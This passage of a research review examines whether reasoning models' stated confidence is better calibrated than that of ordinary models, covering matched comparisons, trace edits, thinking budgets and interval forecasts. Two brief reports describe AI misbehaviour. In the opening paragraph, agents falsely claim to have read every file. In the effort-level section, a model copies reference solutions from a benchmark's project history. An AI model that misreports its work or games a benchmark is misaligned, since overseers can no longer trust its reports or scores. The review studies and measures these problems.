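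Smyth and colleagues did not ask for a probability or vary the amount of reasoning, so their results can't show whether longer reasoning would have helped. But the results avoid the ambiguity in MuSoBench's confidence prompt, because a claim to have read every file is a claim about completeness. The agents also had a record of which files they had opened, which contradicted the claim. Agents that made the false claim missed the defects that the researchers had planted in the files about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

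## Reasoning models compared with ordinary models

On questions with one right answer, the stated confidence of reasoning models is usually better calibrated than that of ordinary models. In the largest matched comparison, Yoon and colleagues tested reasoning models against ordinary versions of the same base models, then edited the reasoning traces to find out which parts affect calibration. Their results suggest that a trace's content matters more than its length. But the size of the improvement depends heavily on how researchers ask about confidence, and recent reasoning models differ widely in calibration.

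### Six reasoning models and six sets of questions

Yoon and colleagues compared three reasoning models (R1-Distill-Qwen, QwQ and OR1-Preview) with Qwen2.5-Instruct, an ordinary model built on the same base model. They also compared GLM-Z1 with GLM-4, EXAONE-Deep with EXAONE-3.5, and Qwen3's thinking mode with its non-thinking mode. All the models in this main comparison have about 32 billion parameters.

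Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets. TriviaQA and NonambigQA contain short factual questions. The other four sets are the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, two difficult multiple-choice benchmarks. The researchers prompted every model to reason its way to an answer, then assess its confidence step by step, then choose one of the ten confidence bands. Three of the reasoning models rarely assessed their confidence, so the researchers inserted a sentence into the models' thinking to start the assessment. As a check, they also gave the ordinary models a separate turn to assess their confidence, and the reasoning models were still better calibrated.

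Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with ordinary models on six sets of questions, and report that the reasoning model did better on every calibration measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. However, their main results for the multiple-choice sets leave out ECE. The full results in the appendix include it, and show that R1-Distill has a slightly higher ECE than Qwen2.5 on MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions (0.105 against 0.094). The reasoning model therefore did better on all three measures in 32 comparisons.

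In the three exceptions the researchers report, the ordinary model had the higher AUROC. They found that ordinary models tended to state 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and 85% when it was missing and they had to pick the closest one. They call the resulting advantage unearned. That seems harsh, since not finding the answer among the options is good evidence of a mistake and a reason to lower confidence.

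### Why the trivia questions are the best test

Trivia questions make it easier to compare models' calibration at nearly equal accuracy, because a longer chain of thought rarely helps a model recall a fact. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 answered 71.8% of questions correctly and R1-Distill 72.7%, but R1-Distill's expected calibration error (ECE) was a third as large.

Average confidence exceeds accuracy by at most the expected calibration error (ECE), and by exactly the ECE when no confidence band is underconfident.

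| Questions | Model | Accuracy | ECE | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5 (ordinary) | 71.8% | 0.129 | 84.7% |
| TriviaQA | R1-Distill (reasoning) | 72.7% | 0.042 | 76.9% |
| NonambigQA | GLM-4 (ordinary) | 64.0% | 0.246 | 88.6% |
| NonambigQA | GLM-Z1 (reasoning) | 57.0% | 0.209 | 77.9% |
| SuperGPQA, mathematics | EXAONE-3.5 (ordinary) | 34.3% | 0.336 | 67.9% |
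| SuperGPQA, mathematics | EXAONE-Deep (reasoning) | 57.1% | 0.205 | 77.6% |

If the ordinary models were overconfident in every confidence band, R1-Distill's average confidence was at least eight points lower than Qwen2.5's on TriviaQA, and GLM-Z1's was at least eleven points lower than GLM-4's on NonambigQA. GLM-Z1 was also seven points less accurate than GLM-4, but its confidence was low enough that its ECE was still lower. These reasoning models were more cautious, and accuracy can't explain the improvement in calibration.

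On SuperGPQA, by contrast, EXAONE-Deep had a much lower ECE than EXAONE-3.5, but its accuracy was also 23 points higher. If both models were overconfident in every confidence band, the reasoning model's average confidence was about ten points higher. The lower ECE is a calibration gain, but it isn't evidence that the reasoning model was more cautious.

The distribution of confidence levels on TriviaQA fits the same explanation. Qwen2.5 put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence bands. R1-Distill used a wider range of confidence levels, and above 60% its confidence closely matched its accuracy. But its confidence rarely fell below 55%, which is a problem on harder questions. On NonambigQA, where it answered only 49.1% of questions correctly, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.195.

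### The duplicated Qwen3 results

Qwen3 should provide the cleanest comparison, because turning its thinking mode on or off changes the reasoning but not the model. But the preprint reports the same results for Qwen3's thinking mode as for QwQ, a separate model built on the older Qwen2.5. All 24 figures (accuracy, ECE, Brier score and AUROC on six sets of questions) match to three decimal places. This is almost certainly a copying error, so Qwen3's reported drop in ECE on TriviaQA, from 0.207 to 0.063, isn't reliable.

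Excluding one of the two identical rows, the reasoning model did better on all three measures in 26 of the remaining 30 comparisons. Yoon and colleagues still give the count as 33 out of 36 in the abstract of the published NeurIPS version.

Two of the additional experiments have separate figures for Qwen3. In one, the models chose a phrase such as "Highly likely" without seeing any probabilities. Thinking mode lowered Qwen3's ECE from 0.169 to 0.079 on TriviaQA and from 0.370 to 0.246 on NonambigQA. Accuracy rose by only 2.5 and 0.6 points, so nearly all of the improvement on NonambigQA must have come from changes in stated confidence. Thinking mode seems to improve calibration, though the main table can't show by how much.

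### Bands, phrases and plain numbers

In the other experiment, the models stated a probability such as 0.95 instead of choosing a band, and much of the advantage in ECE disappeared.

| Pair (ordinary → reasoning) | TriviaQA: ECE | AUROC | NonambigQA: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill | 0.195 → 0.184 | 0.735 → 0.806 | 0.374 → 0.380 | 0.672 → 0.770 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 0.103 → 0.080 | 0.782 → 0.832 | 0.217 → 0.306 | 0.702 → 0.784 |
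| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 0.163 → 0.133 | 0.688 → 0.841 | 0.357 → 0.330 | 0.647 → 0.796 |
| Qwen3, non-thinking → thinking | 0.238 → 0.169 | 0.739 → 0.808 | 0.379 → 0.380 | 0.659 → 0.725 |

On NonambigQA, only one of the four reasoning models had a lower ECE than its partner, and GLM-Z1's was much higher. The reasoning models had a higher AUROC in all eight comparisons. With plain numbers, they therefore separated right answers from wrong ones better than their partners did, but were not consistently less overconfident.

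Yoon and colleagues regard a plain number as an inferior format for stating confidence, and it did make calibration worse for most of the models. But the format is common. Guan and colleagues, for instance, asked for a number from 0 to 100 in their tests of incomplete lists. The choice of format alone could explain some of the disagreement between studies.

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) measured how much wording affects stated confidence across a range of language models. When they reworded the request for an answer and the model's answer stayed the same, the standard deviation of its stated confidence was only 1.4 points on average. When they reworded the confidence question itself, using seven versions with different scales and terms, the standard deviation was 8.7 points. That is about as large as the difference in ECE between Qwen2.5 and R1-Distill on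 TriviaQA.

### Confidence at each tenth of the trace

To test whether the reasoning itself improves calibration, Yoon and colleagues cut off each reasoning trace at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of its length, and had the model state an answer and its confidence each time. They used only the factual questions, where stopping early changes accuracy relatively little, and fitted a straight line to each measure.

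The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as the trace went on, and the trend was statistically significant in nearly every case. Qwen3's ECE was an exception. The ordinary models mostly had no clear trend. On NonambigQA, their Brier scores were best before they had written any reasoning.

On TriviaQA, however, GLM-Z1's accuracy rose by 0.009 with each tenth of the trace while its ECE fell by about 0.016, so better answers could account for about half of the improvement in ECE. EXAONE-Deep's results on NonambigQA are more convincing because its ECE fell just as fast while its accuracy rose by only 0.002 per tenth.

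Some of the improvement along the trace may also be a recovery from unusually bad calibration at the beginning. At 0%, a reasoning model has to answer without the long chain of thought it was trained to write. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) found that the stated confidence of DeepSeek's R1-32B was a poor guide to correctness in that situation.

### Deleting parts of the trace

Next, the researchers removed particular kinds of content from R1-Distill's finished traces and asked the model again for its answer and confidence. In one condition, they cut the passage in which the model assesses its own confidence. In another, they had GPT-4.1 remove hedging phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" but keep every reasoning step. In a third, GPT-4.1 rewrote the trace to go directly to the answer, without alternatives or backtracking. For comparison, they also tested the model with no trace.

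| Trace | TriviaQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | NonambigQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 | 49.1% | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without the confidence assessment | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 | 49.4% | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without hedging | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 | 50.0% | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without exploring or backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 | 50.0% | 0.341 | 0.728 |
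| No trace | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 | 45.7% | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Removing the confidence assessment made little difference to calibration. Removing the alternatives and backtracking from the reasoning trace hurt calibration most, and Yoon and colleagues conclude that these two behaviors contribute most to good calibration.

But the instructions for straightening the trace also told GPT-4.1 to remove all hedging and to be concise, so this condition combines three changes. In a separate condition, removing only the hedging raised ECE by 0.067 on both sets of questions, about half of the total rise from straightening. The rest could come from removing alternatives, removing backtracking or shortening the text.

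One of the paper's examples shows how drastic the rewriting was. When asked which country's highest order is the Order of the Elephant, the model suggests Denmark, then considers Britain, Canada, Sweden and Norway, and repeatedly expresses uncertainty. The straightened version is four sentences long and mentions only Denmark. A reader who saw only that version would also be more confident in the answer, despite having no more knowledge of the subject.

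The deletions show that the model's stated confidence depends on the text in its context. Accuracy changed by less than one point, so the model was stating higher confidence in much the same answers. A one-sided trace also left ECE about as high as no trace did, so a short argument for the chosen answer seems to improve calibration very little.

The experiment can't show that exploring alternative answers gave the model a better understanding of what it knew, because the exploring happened before GPT-4.1 edited the trace. Having alternatives visible when the model states its confidence may be enough to reduce overconfidence, whether or not the model seriously considered them. One could separate the effect of the alternatives from that of length by adding a few to an ordinary model's short trace, or by cutting an equal amount of text from a long trace while keeping the alternatives.

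### Hedging lowers confidence without finding the errors

R1-Distill's AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.782 to 0.837 without hedging. Its stated confidence was now almost always 95% or 65%, and its answers were generally right at 95% and wrong at 65%. Yoon and colleagues attribute the higher AUROC to the model using only two confidence bands.

Using fewer bands can't explain it, though. Merging two neighbouring bands turns every comparison between them into a tie, which raises AUROC only if wrong answers had been more likely than right ones to fall in the higher band. A simpler explanation is that hedging had also lowered the model's confidence in many of its right answers. Hedging reduced overconfidence on average but made the errors harder to pick out.

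*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) supports this explanation with a different method. It samples eight traces from Qwen3-4B for each of 250 competition mathematics problems and compares traces for the same problem to control for difficulty. In the thinking version of the model, traces with self-correction were right 27 percentage points more often than those without it. For traces with statements of uncertainty, the difference was only one point. In the ordinary version, the differences were 8 points for self-correction and minus 9 for statements of uncertainty. These results suggest that "I'm not sure" in a long trace is often just a habit of style, but they are correlations in one small model and concern accuracy rather than stated confidence.

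### Teaching ordinary models by example

If long chains of thought improve calibration by themselves, an ordinary model should become better calibrated when it writes one. Yoon and colleagues tested this by putting three of R1-Distill's traces in the prompt as examples, without further training.

| Model | TriviaQA: ECE before | After | NonambigQA: ECE before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.135 | 0.091 | 0.309 | 0.269 |
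| GLM-4 | 0.150 | 0.029 | 0.338 | 0.126 |
| EXAONE-3.5 | 0.118 | 0.096 | 0.326 | 0.279 |

All three models improved on both sets of questions, and AUROC rose as well. GLM-4 matched GLM-Z1, the version trained for reasoning, on TriviaQA and did much better than it on NonambigQA (0.126 against 0.209).

The "before" figures overstate GLM-4's gains. They come from the version of the test in which ordinary models assessed their confidence in a separate turn, which made GLM-4's calibration worse. With the usual single prompt, GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA was 0.084, so the examples reduced it by about two thirds rather than four fifths.

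This experiment shows that a model can be better calibrated without reasoning training. In their NeurIPS abstract, Yoon and colleagues also claim that it fully isolates slow thinking, their term for exploring, checking and backtracking, as the source of the gains. But R1-Distill's traces are also longer and full of hedging, and an ordinary model could have copied any of these features. Removing hedging alone accounted for about half of the damage in the deletion experiment, so the examples can't separate the effect of exploration from that of the other features.

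Making a finished trace longer was less useful. When the researchers appended "Wait" to the reasoning models' traces and let them continue for further rounds, the Brier score on NonambigQA did not reliably improve. The researchers conclude that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the quantity. Model size also seems to matter, since reasoning models had a greater advantage over ordinary ones among larger models.

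### A test with known odds

All of these tests judge confidence by whether individual answers are right. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, added a test in which they could use US life tables to calculate the true chance of being right. They gave a model a person's sex and minimum age, then asked it to guess the age at death and state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. A guess is likely to be within 20 years for a man who has reached 80, but unlikely to be within one year when the model is told only that the person is male.

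The study tests eleven models, five of them marketed as reasoning models, on five other sets of questions. Across all the sets, the models' average stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. This pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect, also occurs in people. It appears whenever accuracy changes more with difficulty than confidence does. If the same questions are easier for a reasoning model, this effect alone would make it less overconfident.

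The life-expectancy test avoids that problem, because the best possible score is 56.8% and both groups came close to it.

| Life-expectancy test | Score | Average confidence | ECE | Hard-easy coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 54.2% | 53.5% | 0.037 | 0.168 |
| Six ordinary models | 52.8% | 66.5% | 0.150 | 0.732 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.031 | 0.053 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.3% | 63.7% | 0.124 | 0.782 |

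The last column shows how fast overconfidence grows with difficulty. The coefficient is near 0 if a model's confidence falls as much as its chance of being right, and near 1 if its confidence stays the same regardless of difficulty. By this measure, DeepSeek-V3 barely adjusted its confidence and DeepSeek-R1 adjusted it almost perfectly. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others.

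These differences are much larger than those Yoon and colleagues found, but the groups are less well matched. The ordinary group includes older and smaller models, such as Claude Haiku 3 and an eight-billion-parameter Llama. It also includes Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google built to reason before answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash's coefficient of 0.192 is close to the reasoning models' average.

The task is also unusual because the uncertainty is about when a stranger will die, not whether the model has made a mistake. A model can calculate the answer with a rough knowledge of how life tables work, and Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the tables may have been in some models' training data. A reasoning model could therefore do well just because it is better at calculating probabilities, so a good result wouldn't show that it can judge its own answers to history questions equally well.

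### When the prompt asks only for the answer

Xia and colleagues compared ten ways of measuring confidence in eleven models, some ordinary and some trained for reasoning, on four sets of short factual questions, including TriviaQA. Stated confidence did badly overall, with an average ECE across models that ranged from 0.15 on a set of science questions to 0.61 on PopQA, which includes many questions about little-known people and things.

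The prompts may be part of the reason. They told models to give only the answer, so even the reasoning models may have written little or no reasoning first. In the deletion experiment, R1-Distill without its reasoning trace had an ECE of 0.150 on TriviaQA, slightly worse than ordinary Qwen2.5 with its usual short chain of thought (0.129). This suggests that training a model to reason doesn't improve its stated confidence much unless it reasons before answering.

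Xia and colleagues also point out that a model can be well calibrated without judging its own answer. In a simulation, they gave each question a random difficulty between 0 and 1 and set the confidence to one minus the difficulty, regardless of the answer. This rule achieved an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, higher than any AUROC in the main TriviaQA comparison. A reasoning model could thus become better calibrated by getting better at recognising hard questions, without getting better at noticing its own errors.

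To tell the two apart, they sampled ten answers to each question and checked whether stated confidence changed with the answer's meaning. Confidence differed by only 3 to 8 points more between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning.

### Newer models

Tests of more recent reasoning models rarely include an ordinary version for comparison, so they measure how well calibrated these models have become but not how much of that is due to reasoning. In July 2026, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

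Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. The worst was another recent model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367. It stated confidence either near 25% or between 80% and 100% for nearly all its answers, and it was severely overconfident on the spatial and word questions. Claude Opus 4.6 was *under*confident on all four types of question. A single average for "reasoning models" therefore hides large differences in overconfidence among recent models.

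A model's accuracy is a poor guide to its calibration. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tests models on logical proofs and finds that only three have respectable average calibration errors: GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 (0.12 each) and Claude Opus 4.5 (0.13). Gemini 3 had the second-highest accuracy, but its calibration error was 0.27, more than twice GPT-5.2's. Claude Opus 4.5 was much better calibrated, though its accuracy was only 41%. The paper concludes that scale and reasoning ability alone don't ensure good calibration.

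### What the stated number tracks

Even in reasoning models, stated confidence may reflect a model's commitment to its answer more than its estimate of the chance that the answer is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) gives models the option of withholding an answer. In both reasoning and ordinary models, stated confidence predicted whether a model would commit to its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

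The same study found that in ordinary models, answer-token probability was consistently better than stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, while in reasoning models, stated confidence was better in four of seven tests. This may be due as much to token probabilities being a weak signal after a long reasoning trace as to the quality of stated confidence.

Reasoning models also seem to have better information about their own accuracy than their stated confidence reflects. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trains a linear probe, a simple classifier, on a model's internal activations at the point where the reasoning ends and the answer begins. The probe predicts whether the answer will be right. On factual questions, its ECE was far lower than that of the model's stated confidence, and it stayed low on benchmarks not used to train it. The probe has the advantage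 of learning from answers already marked right or wrong. But it can only use information in the activations, so the model must have had much of what it needed for a better estimate when it stated its confidence.

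## The same model given more or less room to think

Reasoning models and ordinary models differ in training, which complicates comparisons between them. Varying the thinking budget of a single model avoids this problem. The questions and the confidence prompt also stay the same, and only the amount of reasoning is supposed to change.

The effect of longer reasoning on overconfidence depends mainly on whether it improves the answers. When it does, as on hard science questions, calibration can improve even though the model states higher confidence. On questions where the model either knows the fact or doesn't, accuracy barely changes, and the model often becomes more overconfident.

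### What else changes with the budget

A higher effort setting changes more than how long a model works. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, ran eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, at different effort levels on mathematics problems, science questions and two sets of tasks for software agents. They measured accuracy and cost, not confidence, but their results show that comparing the same model at different budgets doesn't isolate the effect of longer reasoning.

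Giving a model more room to think can change its strategy. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks, an agent can find the reference solution in the project's history. GPT-5.6-sol, one of three GPT-5.6 models in the study, looked it up on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at the "xhigh" setting. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%, so some of the apparent benefit of more reasoning probably came from copying.

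Models also check their work more at higher effort. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 6.6 verification steps at its lowest effort setting and 12.3 at its highest on tasks it passed at both. On tasks it failed at both, the average rose from 4.3 to 5.5. The effort setting therefore changes how much a model explores and revises, as well as the length of its reasoning.

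The model also gets different questions right at different budgets. When GPT-5.6-sol went from high to xhigh effort on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89. Sun and colleagues ran each task once per setting, and a separate check with four runs suggests that chance could explain such reversals. Even so, comparing confidence at two budgets partly means comparing confidence in different answers.

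The token budget can also change how many questions the model answers. The model may run out of tokens before it reaches an answer, or a larger budget may lead it to attempt a question it would otherwise have declined.

### Three effort levels on five benchmarks

Mei and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high effort. They used OpenAI's own setting for o3-mini, while for Claude they estimated how many thinking tokens each level corresponded to and set that number as the budget. They averaged the two models' results.

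On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% from low to high effort and ECE fell by 5.5%. On StrategyQA, whose questions require unstated intermediate steps, neither changed much. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, accuracy rose slightly, but ECE rose much more.

On GPQA, the models became less overconfident because their accuracy rose by more than their confidence, not because they became more cautious. If they were overconfident in every confidence band, their average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE. Taking both reported changes as percentage points, it therefore rose by about 5.3 points (a 10.8-point gain in accuracy minus a 5.5-point fall in ECE). On SimpleQA, under the same assumptions, average confidence rose by the sum of the increases in accuracy and ECE, although the answers improved little.

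This also explains why the paper's abstract and results section differ. According to the abstract, reasoning models "become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning", but in the results section Mei and colleagues report that deeper reasoning improves both accuracy and calibration on average. The results section better describes the overall effect. The abstract's claim holds for SimpleQA and for questions that the models always got wrong.

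Other results in the paper suggest that the models' confidence responded only weakly to difficulty. Across the benchmarks, ECE and accuracy had an almost perfect negative correlation for three of the four models tested. The correlation was −1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and weakest for Claude, at −0.69. A model would produce this pattern if it stated nearly the same confidence on every benchmark.

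### Questions missed at every level

Mei and colleagues next looked only at questions that a model answered wrongly at all three effort levels. From low to high effort, ECE on these questions rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude.

Since accuracy on these questions is zero in every confidence band, ECE is simply the average confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}_b - 0\bigr| = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i$$

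With more reasoning, o3-mini's average stated confidence in its wrong answers therefore rose by seven points. Changes in accuracy can't explain this rise, so it is the paper's clearest evidence that more reasoning can increase overconfidence.

But the test leaves out every question on which longer reasoning corrected a mistake. It also needs a comparison with the questions the models always got right. If confidence rose by seven points on those too, o3-mini would be no worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, and its AUROC would hardly change. Mei and colleagues measured only calibration error, so their results can't show whether confidence rose in general or only on mistakes.

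### A fresh copy looks for flaws

A model can also use extra reasoning to review an answer it has already given. Mei and colleagues gave a model's finished trace to the same model in a new session and asked how likely the original answer was to be right. They did not ask for a new answer, so accuracy stayed fixed and any change in ECE came from confidence alone.

The copy was given one of three prompts. The first neutrally asked it to reason about its uncertainty. The second told it to find flaws in the trace, and the third did the same without showing it the earlier confidence. On average, the neutral prompt raised ECE slightly, while the two flaw-finding prompts lowered it, especially on SimpleQA.

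The effect depended on the model. Calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but got worse for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose share of answers in the 90–95% confidence band nearly doubled. Mei and colleagues suggest that the details of Claude's closed implementation may be responsible, but o3-mini is also closed.

The copies may have become better calibrated by lowering their confidence in everything, rather than by finding real mistakes. A request to find flaws implies that there are some, and a general drop in confidence improves the calibration of a badly overconfident model. The same drop would be expected to hurt calibration on an easier set, and the strictest prompt did slightly raise ECE on StrategyQA, which is easier. The neutral prompt is a fairer test of whether rereading a trace reduces overconfidence, and it didn't help on average.

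### Attempting questions instead of declining them

A model can also express confidence by choosing whether to answer. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions, including SimpleQA, without access to outside sources. They told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise say "I don't know". Answering under this instruction implies high confidence, so a wrong answer is overconfident.

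More thinking did not consistently raise accuracy for most of the models. o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens, but its accuracy hardly changed. Several models also gave more wrong answers. On SimpleQA, the share of questions answered wrongly rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b.

Zhao and colleagues looked at the questions that gpt-oss-20b answered wrongly at the higher effort but not at the lower one. The model had declined 95.0% of them at the lower effort. Nearly all of the increase in wrong answers therefore came from the model becoming more willing to guess, and it rarely replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

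Two models changed in the opposite direction, with more thinking making them more cautious but not more knowledgeable. At higher effort, Grok-3 mini's rate of wrong answers on SimpleQA fell by 4.4 points, and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B improved by more than 12 points. In 93.1% of the cases where Grok-3 mini avoided an earlier error, it declined to answer rather than finding the right answer.

The limit on accuracy has a simple mathematical basis. Let $A$ be the correct answer to a question $c$, $\hat p$ the trained model and $\hat R$ the answer it gives after any amount of reasoning. Zhao and colleagues apply a standard result of information theory, the data-processing inequality:

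$$I(A;\hat R \mid c) \le I(A;\hat p \mid c)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The final answer can't contain more information about the truth than the model already had. If a question has $m$ equally likely answers, a second standard result puts a floor under the error rate:

$$\Pr[\hat R \ne A \mid c] \ge 1 - \frac{I(A;\hat p \mid c) + \log 2}{\log m}$$

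For example, if a model has no information about someone's birthday ($I = 0$) and there are 365 possible dates ($m = 365$), it will be wrong at least 88% of the time however long it thinks. (A random guess would be wrong 99.7% of the time, so the bound is loose.) The formula limits accuracy but not confidence. A well-calibrated model would decline the question at every effort level, so the formula doesn't explain why gpt-oss-20b became more willing to answer.

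If missing information is the problem, more thinking should help once the model can look things up. Zhao and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 mini on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts. With a search tool, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, accuracy didn't change when the model used nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens, and wrong answers rose by more than 10 percentage points. The gains with search can't be attributed to reasoning alone, because a model with a larger budget can also run more searches.

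These findings concern the effect of extending a model's thinking. Zhao and colleagues note that turning thinking mode on can still help compared with leaving it off. Their results are therefore compatible with Yoon and colleagues' finding that reasoning models were better calibrated on trivia questions. They also agree with Yoon and colleagues' finding that adding "Wait" to finished traces brought no reliable improvement.

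### Predicting how confident climate scientists are

In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) tested the widest range of thinking budgets, from 0 to 24,576 tokens on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They concluded that longer reasoning consistently makes calibration worse, but they did not measure the model's confidence in its own answers.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) labels many statements in its reports with a confidence level of low, medium, high or very high. Lacombe and colleagues removed the label from 300 such statements and asked the model to predict it. They did the same with the International Agency for Research on Cancer's ratings of how strong the evidence is that a substance or exposure causes cancer.

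Bias on the climate statements is the model's average score minus the experts', with the four confidence levels scored from 0 to 3. A positive bias means that the model overestimated the experts' confidence on average. A model with a positive bias can still be underconfident about its own predictions, for example if it is 30% sure of each label and gets 40% of them right.

| Thinking budget (tokens) | Climate statements: accuracy | Upward bias |
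|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.7% | 6% |
| 64–192 (best result) | 45.0% | – |
| 384 | – | 21.3% |
| 768 | 35.7% | – |
| 24,576 | 41.7% | – |

On the carcinogen ratings, the bias rose from 15.6% with no thinking to 35.6% at 320 tokens. Accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as the model was allowed to reason.

The two increases in bias are large, but both happened within the first 400 tokens of a range that extends to more than 24,000. They show that bias differs between no thinking and brief thinking, but they are little evidence of whether a model that already thinks for thousands of tokens becomes more biased by thinking longer. Accuracy on the climate statements also recovered at the largest budgets. Its early rise was only ten more correct labels out of 300.

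Models may do worse at small budgets partly because their reasoning is cut off. Zhao and colleagues found that the same model often couldn't finish reasoning about factual questions under a low budget. Its accuracy on SimpleQA rose by more than six points when the budget increased from 256 to 1,024 tokens. Lacombe and colleagues interpret the drop in accuracy as a sign of too much reasoning, but unfinished reasoning could also have caused it.

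With web search, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on the climate statements rose to 88.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence matters more than deeper reasoning, which fits Zhao and colleagues' results. But the search here may have found the labels themselves, since the IPCC prints them next to the statements in its public reports.

### Ranges for unknown quantities

In two studies from April 2026, models gave numerical ranges instead of single answers, and the results on reasoning effort seem to conflict. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) found no significant effect of effort on how often the ranges contained the true value. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that higher effort generally helped.

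Hobor and colleagues gave models 400 questions about statistics that can be calculated from real datasets but don't appear word for word in published sources. One question was what percentage of people in Germany are extremely high in conscientiousness. The models had to answer from memory with an estimate and a 95% range. For every combination of model and effort level, the ranges contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, when they should have contained it 95% of the time.

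Across the nine reasoning models, coverage did not differ significantly between low, medium and high effort (p = 0.25). With about 3,000 usable answers at each level, the test would almost certainly have detected a general rise of seven points. The ranges did widen relative to the estimates as effort increased (p = 0.001). Hobor and colleagues also cite OpenEstimate, an earlier benchmark of numerical estimates on which effort made little difference.

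Qin and Andriushchenko used 1,000 questions about numbers in the news that weren't known until later, such as the silver supply deficit in 2025. To test the effect of reasoning effort, they gave models each question with some background information and asked for a 90% range. The ranges contained the true number much more often than in the other study, but still less than 90% of the time.

| Model | Coverage: low effort | Medium | High | Interval score: low effort | Medium | High |
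|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% | 7.43 | 6.97 | 7.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% | 8.35 | 8.12 | 7.80 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | – | 65.0% | 8.62 | – | 8.29 |

The interval score penalises wide ranges as well as misses. For a range from $l$ to $u$ and a true value $y$, it is

$$(\log u - \log l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\times(\text{distance by which } \log y \text{ falls outside the range})$$

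where $\alpha$ is 0.1 for a 90% range. Lower scores are better. With natural logarithms, a range from 100 to 200 scores 0.69 if the true value is 150. If the true value is 250, the score is 0.69 + 20 × 0.22, or about 5.2. Claude Opus 4.5's score improved along with its coverage, so its gain did not come just from wider ranges.

The disagreement is smaller than it first appears, because only Opus 4.5 improved by much. Its coverage rose by 7.2 points between low and high effort. The other three models' coverage changed by less than three points, and GPT-5.1's fell. Qin and Andriushchenko give no error margins, but with 1,000 questions, two independent measurements of the same coverage would often differ by two points.

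But Opus 4.5 was in both studies, so its gain on the news forecasts is still unexplained. Hobor and colleagues don't report its coverage at each level of effort, but they report its typical error, which hardly changed. The comparison across levels is useful because Opus gave a usable answer to more than 98% of their questions at every level.

| Model | News forecasts: coverage, low → high effort | Statistics from memory: median error, low → high | Unusable answers, low → high |
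|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% → 72.6% | 23.6% → 22.9% | 1.8% → 1.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% → 72.7% | 79.6% → 82.4% | 11.5% → 10.2% |
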